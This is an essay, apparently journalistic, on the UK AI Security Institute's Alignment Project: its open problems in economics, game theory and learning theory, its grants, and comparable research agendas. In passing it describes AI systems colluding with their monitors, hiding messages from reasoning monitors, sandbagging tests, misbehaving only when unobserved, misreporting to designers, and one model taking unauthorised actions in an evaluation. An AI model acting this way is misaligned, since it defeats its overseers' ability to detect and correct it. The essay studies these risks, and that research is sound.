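*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who hires an agent and sees only the output. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but not necessarily all of them, and judges each contract by its worst case. Suppose the agent gets half of the output and has a known action that yields 100 on average and costs the agent 20 in effort. This action earns the agent 50 − 20 = 30 on average. The agent will switch to an unknown action only if it earns at least as much, which requires an average output of at least 60.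 The principal keeps the other half, so it is sure of at least 30 on average.

A fixed share works well because the principal's only useful knowledge is the least the agent will accept, and sharing the output means that this minimum guarantees the principal a minimum too. Carroll proved that no other kind of contract gives a better guarantee than the best fixed share, although he suspected that choosing between contracts at random might. In this example the best share is about 45%, which raises the guarantee slightly, to 30.6.

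Now suppose the agent has another action, which costs it nothing and yields either 200 or −1,000 with equal chance. The agent takes half of any gain and bears none of the losses, so its expected payoff is 50 and it prefers this to the known action. The principal gains 100 half the time and loses 1,000 half the time, for an average of −450.

Carroll's model excludes this case by setting the lowest possible output at zero. He says in a footnote that the theorem still holds with a different minimum if the contract pays the agent a share of output above that minimum. But the guarantee may then be worthless. With a minimum of −1,000, the best contract pays the agent about 13% of the amount by which output exceeds −1,000. The agent gets about 148 for work that yields 100, and the principal is guaranteed only an average loss of no more than about 177, so it would be better not to hire the agent.

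If the agent could cover losses, the principal could sell it the whole business for 80 and be safe whatever the agent did, but an AI system has no money of its own to lose. Carroll also warns that his model does not suit agents who might gain a great deal from bad actions, such as stealing all the output. A misaligned AI could easily be in that position.

AISI therefore asks economists which mechanism is best when reducing the chance of harm also makes the system less useful. A related question is whether to train AI systems to be short-sighted. The benefits of acquiring power usually come later, so a system that cares only about the next hour has little reason to seek it, but such a system may be bad at long projects. AISI also asks how to deal with actions that no contract can cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield have compared AI alignment to the problem of incomplete contracts between people,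 where laws and social norms fill many of the gaps.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address this kind of problem. Fudenberg and Liang come close to the case that Carroll leaves out, because their AI may want to hurt its designer. The designer uses the AI's advice without knowing whether the AI is friendly or hostile. Both types know the true probabilities of events, but the hostile one can misreport them in any way the designer cannot rule out. Fudenberg and Liang study how limiting the AI's information and discretion can bound the damage, and do not try to detect the hostile type.

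*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) presents a more general theory in which the designer is uncertain about the AI's preferences, available actions and information. The designer commits to rewards for each action, which can depend on what the AI reports about itself. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) considers lasting relationships. It separates what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do, and treats future permissions as an incentive, since an agent's current behaviour can affect the rules it faces later. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) addresses the earlier decision of whether to delegate at all. It treats both the agent's alignment and its ability as uncertain, whereas classic models of delegation assume that the principal knows how the agent's aims differ from its own.

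All of this theory depends on how AI systems respond to incentives. A contract motivates people because they already want money. Training can give a model its goals, so a reward in training does not play quite the same role as a wage. A model also might not have stable preferences.

### Bounded rationality

Most economic models assume that agents find their best strategy. AISI describes three ways of predicting what a powerful AI system would do: extrapolating from current models, calculating the best strategy for an agent with unlimited computing power, and doing the same for an agent with limited computing power. The theorems on prover-estimator debate assume limited computing power. AISI asks whether behavioural economics or another field could offer a model that predicts meaningfully different behaviour.

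For example, people often stop looking once they have found an acceptable answer, even when they have time to continue. A debater with this habit might settle for a decent counterargument when it could have found a decisive one. The equilibrium of the debate game could then differ from the one in the theorems.

It is also unclear how to model "more capable". Scalable oversight may involve a series of AI systems, each helping to align a more capable one. A weak judge can catch up with a system that is only faster by taking more time, but more time might not help if the system has concepts that the judge lacks. AISI asks whether some plausible account of capability would make scalable oversight impossible. It suggests studying cases where both the human and the AI have limits but the human's are much tighter.

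### Open-source game theory and collusion

Open-source game theory studies players who can read some or all of each other's code. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary players both defect. But suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz described equilibria of this kind in 2004.

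Requiring identical code is fragile because changing a single comment would end the cooperation. Andrew Critch and colleagues, whose 2022 list of open problems AISI recommends, studied programs that try to prove what the opponent will do. Two programs that defect unless they can prove that the other will cooperate end up cooperating, given enough time to search for a proof. Surprisingly, two that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting.

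Cooperation like this might be welcome between AI systems working for different people, but it would be dangerous between an AI system and the monitor that is supposed to report its misbehaviour. Yudkowsky objects to debate on the grounds that capable systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, which would be this kind of equilibrium. AISI asks for mechanisms that prevent an agent and its monitor from colluding. It also suggests using the theory to work out how visible AI systems should be to each other and to people, since visibility can help both cooperation and collusion.

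AI systems might be able to collude without communicating. Two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main station. Two copies of a model could likewise share conventions that no person would guess, which would make their collusion harder to detect.

Economists may also need a different definition of equilibrium. One common definition, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules out threats that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came. An AI that can show its code may be able to prove that it would carry out such a threat anyway, so this definition could exclude outcomes that might happen. Many safety proposals also require two models to be independent, and AISI asks what that means. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

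### The other nine fields

An AI system could hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and a monitor reading its reasoning would miss them. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks whether there are theoretical limits to how much natural language can conceal. The strongest known methods for hiding messages usually need much deeper computations than a language model performs internally, so it is unclear whether models could learn them.

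AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* includes the problem of how to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to find by random testing. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion answers, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A misaligned model might deliberately misbehave this rarely, only when human supervision would fail.

Learning theory studies how training determines what a model does in situations the training did not cover. Infinitely many functions can match the same training examples and differ everywhere else. Which one a model learns depends on choices such as its architecture and training method, and in the worst case the learned function behaves well only until deployment. AISI's *Learning Theory* has 59 numbered problems in eight areas. It divides them into 32 "established subproblems" and 27 "new questions where we are not aware of prior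 work", so a newcomer can see whether a problem has existing literature to read first.

The area on training data shows the difference between established subproblems and new questions. Researchers already use influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. In one established subproblem, AISI asks for methods that work on whole clusters of data and could identify the smallest set to remove to suppress a harmful ability. The corresponding new question is how to construct data that would produce a desired behaviour, using what AISI calls a "data distribution compiler".

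Forgetting also appears in both categories. Researchers have already studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities when it trains on new data, but AISI knew of no work that put a mathematical limit on how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints. The division between the categories is not always this clear. For instance, both contain a question about how AI systems could abstain in unsafe cases while keeping total losses bounded.

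Some of the learning theory problems fill gaps in the earlier list from the debate safety case, which had no entry on online training. AISI asks whether developers could apply something like online training to actions a model is still considering, to catch a disastrous one before the model takes it. Another problem is that people care about things like suffering and biodiversity, which a model never observes directly. AISI asks when a model could work out what people really value from the evidence it has. Where it could not, upper and lower bounds might still be tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

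The remaining six fields are more experimental. A representative question from each is:

- Reinforcement learning: how much reward is a model giving up through exploration hacking? AISI suggests taking the best of many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much improvement further exploration should bring.
- Cognitive science: would training work better if it gave more weight to ratings from confident people? AISI's *Cognitive Science* also asks researchers to try prover-estimator debate with human participants, which nobody had done.
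- Interpretability: are there "universal lying mechanisms" that any AI system would have to use in order to deceive? If so, AISI's *Interpretability* offers some hope that lie detectors built for today's models would work on stronger ones.
- Benchmark design: can researchers measure how good a model's research advice is? AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for a test whose scores do not simply rise with general capability.
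- Post-training and elicitation: can a model learn from the consistency of its own answers, without human labels? This has worked on short problems, but AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* notes that nobody knows whether checking a fixed number of related questions is enough to make a model consistent overall.
- AI control: how can developers prevent AI systems from causing harm even if the systems try to?

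The amount of detail varies widely between fields. The Alignment Project's August 2025 overview says this mostly reflects what AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on, not which fields matter most. It adds that many of the alignment questions focus on scalable oversight and debate. Even in economics, two of the four headings include problems explicitly about debate. The overview says future versions will bring other areas up to a similar level of detail. *Our priority research areas*, AISI's version on the project's website, repeats this plan but omits the sentence about debate. Both versions invite proposals on problems outside the list and refer applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

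## The grants, and how a government's list differs from those of companies and academics

The Alignment Project launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities to fund work on the problems it listed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital for companies. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Anthropic and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

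By February 2026 the Alignment Project's funding had reached £27 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute had joined, and OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. This was a lot for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. But ARIA had already committed £59 million to its own programme, Safeguarded AI.

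### How the fund chose projects

Applicants first sent in an outline with up to 500 words on the problem. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Researchers at the Institute, acting as "research sponsors", reviewed the outlines and then spent about a month helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the full applications, to keep sponsors from championing proposals they had helped to write.

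According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about one in 13 of all applications and three in five of those shortlisted. The grantees are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants started at £50,000, and £27 million across 60 projects averages about £450,000 each.

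### Four of the projects

One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues to work on a problem from the list, how to set rules for an AI system whose goals and abilities are unknown. Their preliminary paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, came out in September 2026. It deals in part with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model can hide abilities it has but cannot fake abilities it lacks.

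Suppose a developer tests a model and then decides what to let it do. If stronger models are better aligned, the developer will give the most freedom to those that score well, so a strong model gains nothing by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The developer does as well as if it had known everything about the model beforehand. If stronger models are worse aligned, the developer would want to restrict them more, so a strong model gains by sandbagging. Testing then doesn't help the developer, and the best policy is to give every model the same permissions.

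The results come from a simple model in which each action is a number and misalignment shifts the number that the AI prefers. They still identify a practical concern about whether alignment improves or worsens as models become more capable. The paper also proves that a weak and possibly biased monitor can get ideal behaviour out of a stronger system if the developer designs the monitor's choice of rewards well. The proof assumes that the monitor can see how the stronger system is biased, for example by reading its reasoning, but a capable deceiver would try to hide this.

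A second project tested alignment midtraining, a method that bears on the learning theory problems. A developer trains a model on large amounts of text about how it should behave before training it on examples of tasks. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models had been trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

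The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

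Midtraining did help somewhat with rules that the later examples left out, raising the largest model's compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. Baines and colleagues used publicly known methods in an invented setting, and companies may have better methods. Even so, a developer who relied on midtraining to cover gaps in later training would need to keep that later training almost free of contrary examples.

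The other two projects had announced plans but no results by February 2026. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen has two years of funding for five researchers to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute also worries that models could detect its own tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell transcripts of these tests from records of real use, and the models did little better than chance. This suggests the tests are realistic, although a model might still sabotage work only when it is very confident that it won't be caught.

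Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is applying the statistics of rare events to failures too infrequent for ordinary testing to find. The list includes this problem under probabilistic methods. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the project is one of four in Canada that each receive $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year.

### The second round and Resolution

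In February 2026 the Institute and the government both said that a second round would open that summer. The Institute now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but gives no reason. It expects to run other academic grants.

Part of the explanation may be that several people who had run the fund left. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit there. Two colleagues from the Alignment Team, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, became co-founders, and more of the team followed. They joined with Timaeus, a research group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop during training. The new organisation, Resolution, was originally called Sequent.

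Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has committed $108 million to Resolution and will add $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. The committed part alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million. Resolution went from the first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The Alignment Project took more than five months from its application deadline to its announcement, though it had 800 applications to review.

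An economist or complexity theorist could apply to the Alignment Project and stay at a university. Resolution plans to spend most of its money on computing and its own staff, 40 to 80 people within two years, with only a small budget for grants to others. Unless the Institute or someone else opens another fund like the Alignment Project, outsiders no longer have an obvious place to apply for money to work on the listed problems.

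The Institute itself continues to work on alignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., November 2026) examines why an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions during one of the Institute's cyber evaluations that July. Such work is closer to the Institute's testing of existing models than to the theory on its list.

### Four lists compared

Three other lists from 2025 make useful comparisons. For *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important, and presented the result as a sample, not a complete list. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes at length how a developer could prevent severe harm. It considers deliberate misuse and misalignment in depth, and its defence against misalignment is both to train the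 model well and to monitor and restrict it in case the training failed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers from universities, companies and governments. It groups its priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment.

| | Alignment Project | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Singapore Consensus |
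|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the problems | Partly gaps in safety cases, restated by academic field | Suggestions from staff | Routes to severe harm, and defences against them | Discussion among invited experts |
| Precision | From exact mathematical questions to broad topics | Research directions with ideas for experiments | A strategy with open problems in each part | Broad priorities |
| Model access assumed | None for theory, varied for experiments | Often open models, sometimes their internal activity | Often a developer's own access | Varied |
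| Money attached | £27 million in one round | None | None | None |
| Left out | Little, though the wider agenda omits sensitive work | Anthropic's own research plans | Detailed treatment of accidents and structural risks | Priorities without broad agreement |
| Where a newcomer can start | A question in their own field | A small experiment | One component, such as monitoring | Choosing an area |

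The lists have many methods in common. Google DeepMind's document also treats debate as a leading form of oversight, and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who led the work on prover-estimator debate, co-wrote it. Anthropic's list includes oversight in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. The government's list stands out more for its economics and complexity theory. Hilton says the Institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

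The government's list also has the most exact questions. For example, a proof could settle whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. No single result would settle whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually produced its answer, which is one of Anthropic's topics. But exact questions are often harder to start on. The circuit question takes years of training in complexity theory to approach, while a student with a laptop and rented computing time can run a small experiment on Anthropic's topic using an open model.

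This makes sense given the newcomers the Institute wanted to attract. Irving advertised the fund and an invitation-only conference on a forum for users of Lean, a proof checker. Irving (2025) explained in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that the aim was to bring in experts in theory and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety. One forum member asked in reply why complexity theory was relevant.

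The rules favoured the same group. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says lead applicants needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most PhD students could join a project but not lead one. Career changers without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to get approval. Independent researchers could apply, usually through a host organisation that would manage the grant. The Alignment Project offered a professor new to alignment much more than the other three lists, though a beginner in research would probably get further with Anthropic's list.

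### Is a government's list more independent?

The first argument for independent research concerns which problems get studied. Irving once believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, because they have the best models and the most computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". Some work does need a company's resources, but he thinks people there come to see that work as the important part, and that their efforts cover a fairly narrow range of strategies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a compatible reason to fund outsiders, who can pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans and might matter if today's methods stop working.

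Companies paid for part of this independent research, however. OpenAI says its grant does not influence how the fund selects projects and only lets the fund support more of the proposals already vetted. This is believable because full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, months after the list had come out. But the statement covers one round, and OpenAI's case is weak evidence about partners who joined at the start.

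The rules left those partners more room for influence. UK AISI's guidance allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already partners when the Institute published that rule. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation, reserved its contribution for Canadian projects, so at least one funder decided what sort of project it would support. Publication restrictions could also depend on the source of the funding, and UK AISI told applicants that these would be settled case by case. OpenAI's assurance therefore does not cover the whole coalition, though none of this shows that a company steered a grant.

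Members of the advisory board also have ties to organisations in the field. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer notes, and UK AISI lists Sydney Levine as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant to develop an AI system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The board's role is to guide the fund's direction, and a separate panel assessed the applications. The Institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account. It would be hard to assemble a board of experts without such ties in a field this small.

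Commercial interests can affect a list more directly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The Institute sells no such services, although it relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

An organisation can also be independent of companies without being part of a government. Irving writes that the Institute's work is sometimes good because it happens inside the British government, and sometimes because the Institute is an independent organisation full of talented people. The list of problems fits the second description better, since a university or charity could have written it. Being part of a government probably helped more with the fund, which brought in Canadian and Australian public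 bodies and could use an existing system for making grants.

Resolution says it is staying outside the companies to avoid being drawn into the same few research bets, and because it could speak out more easily from outside if it found only evidence that alignment is very hard. But Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Resolution hopes to raise more from several sources, and expects a great deal of new charitable money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market flotation. If it accepts any of this, it will face the same question about company money as the Institute did.

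### Are precise problems still useful to human newcomers?

The Institute wrote its list to attract human specialists, but AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they are best placed to solve the most precisely stated problems. Resolution cites the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane as a sign that automated alignment research may have become possible. It is betting on theory because AI systems can produce far more ideas than people can assess, and a proof rules out many bad ones at once. Experiments then provide a second, different check.

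*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving and Pfau co-wrote, makes the strongest argument against expecting too much from this. Proving a stated result has a clear test of success, but many other alignment tasks are fuzzy because researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the dangerous system.

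On such tasks, training an AI system to produce research that people approve of would tend to leave in the mistakes that people do not notice. Papers written by AI systems that share training data and methods are also less likely to provide independent evidence. In most sciences later work would expose such errors, but in this field a company might release a dangerous system first.

Results so far fit this division. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that reduced ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents found better methods than those proposed by 28 human researchers with AI safety experience. Existing tests could measure all ten failures, and the paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

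Resolution's founders do not really disagree with the paper two of them helped write. They admit that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that current models have less research judgement than the best people, and that automation may not work in time. They are betting that experienced researchers can supply the judgement while AI systems do much of the remaining work. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that competing for senior researchers may reduce the opportunities for junior ones.

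A newcomer who picks a fully specified problem from the list today will probably work on it with an AI system, and may find that the system solves it first. Newcomers can still learn the field's methods from such a problem, and a specialist who understands a machine's proof can ask whether its assumptions hold for real models. But the list is becoming less useful as a source of unsolved theorems for people to prove. People can now contribute more by working on its less fully specified problems, which require a definition of honesty or of independent evidence.

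*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* even proposes some experiments that need non-experts. In one, non-experts would judge work that an expert can assess easily but they cannot. Researchers would treat the expert's verdict as the right answer and measure whether debate or another method improves the non-experts' judgement. In another, non-experts would work with AI assistance on a research problem whose solution came out after the AI's training data ended, and researchers would compare which ways of dividing the work lead to the correct result.
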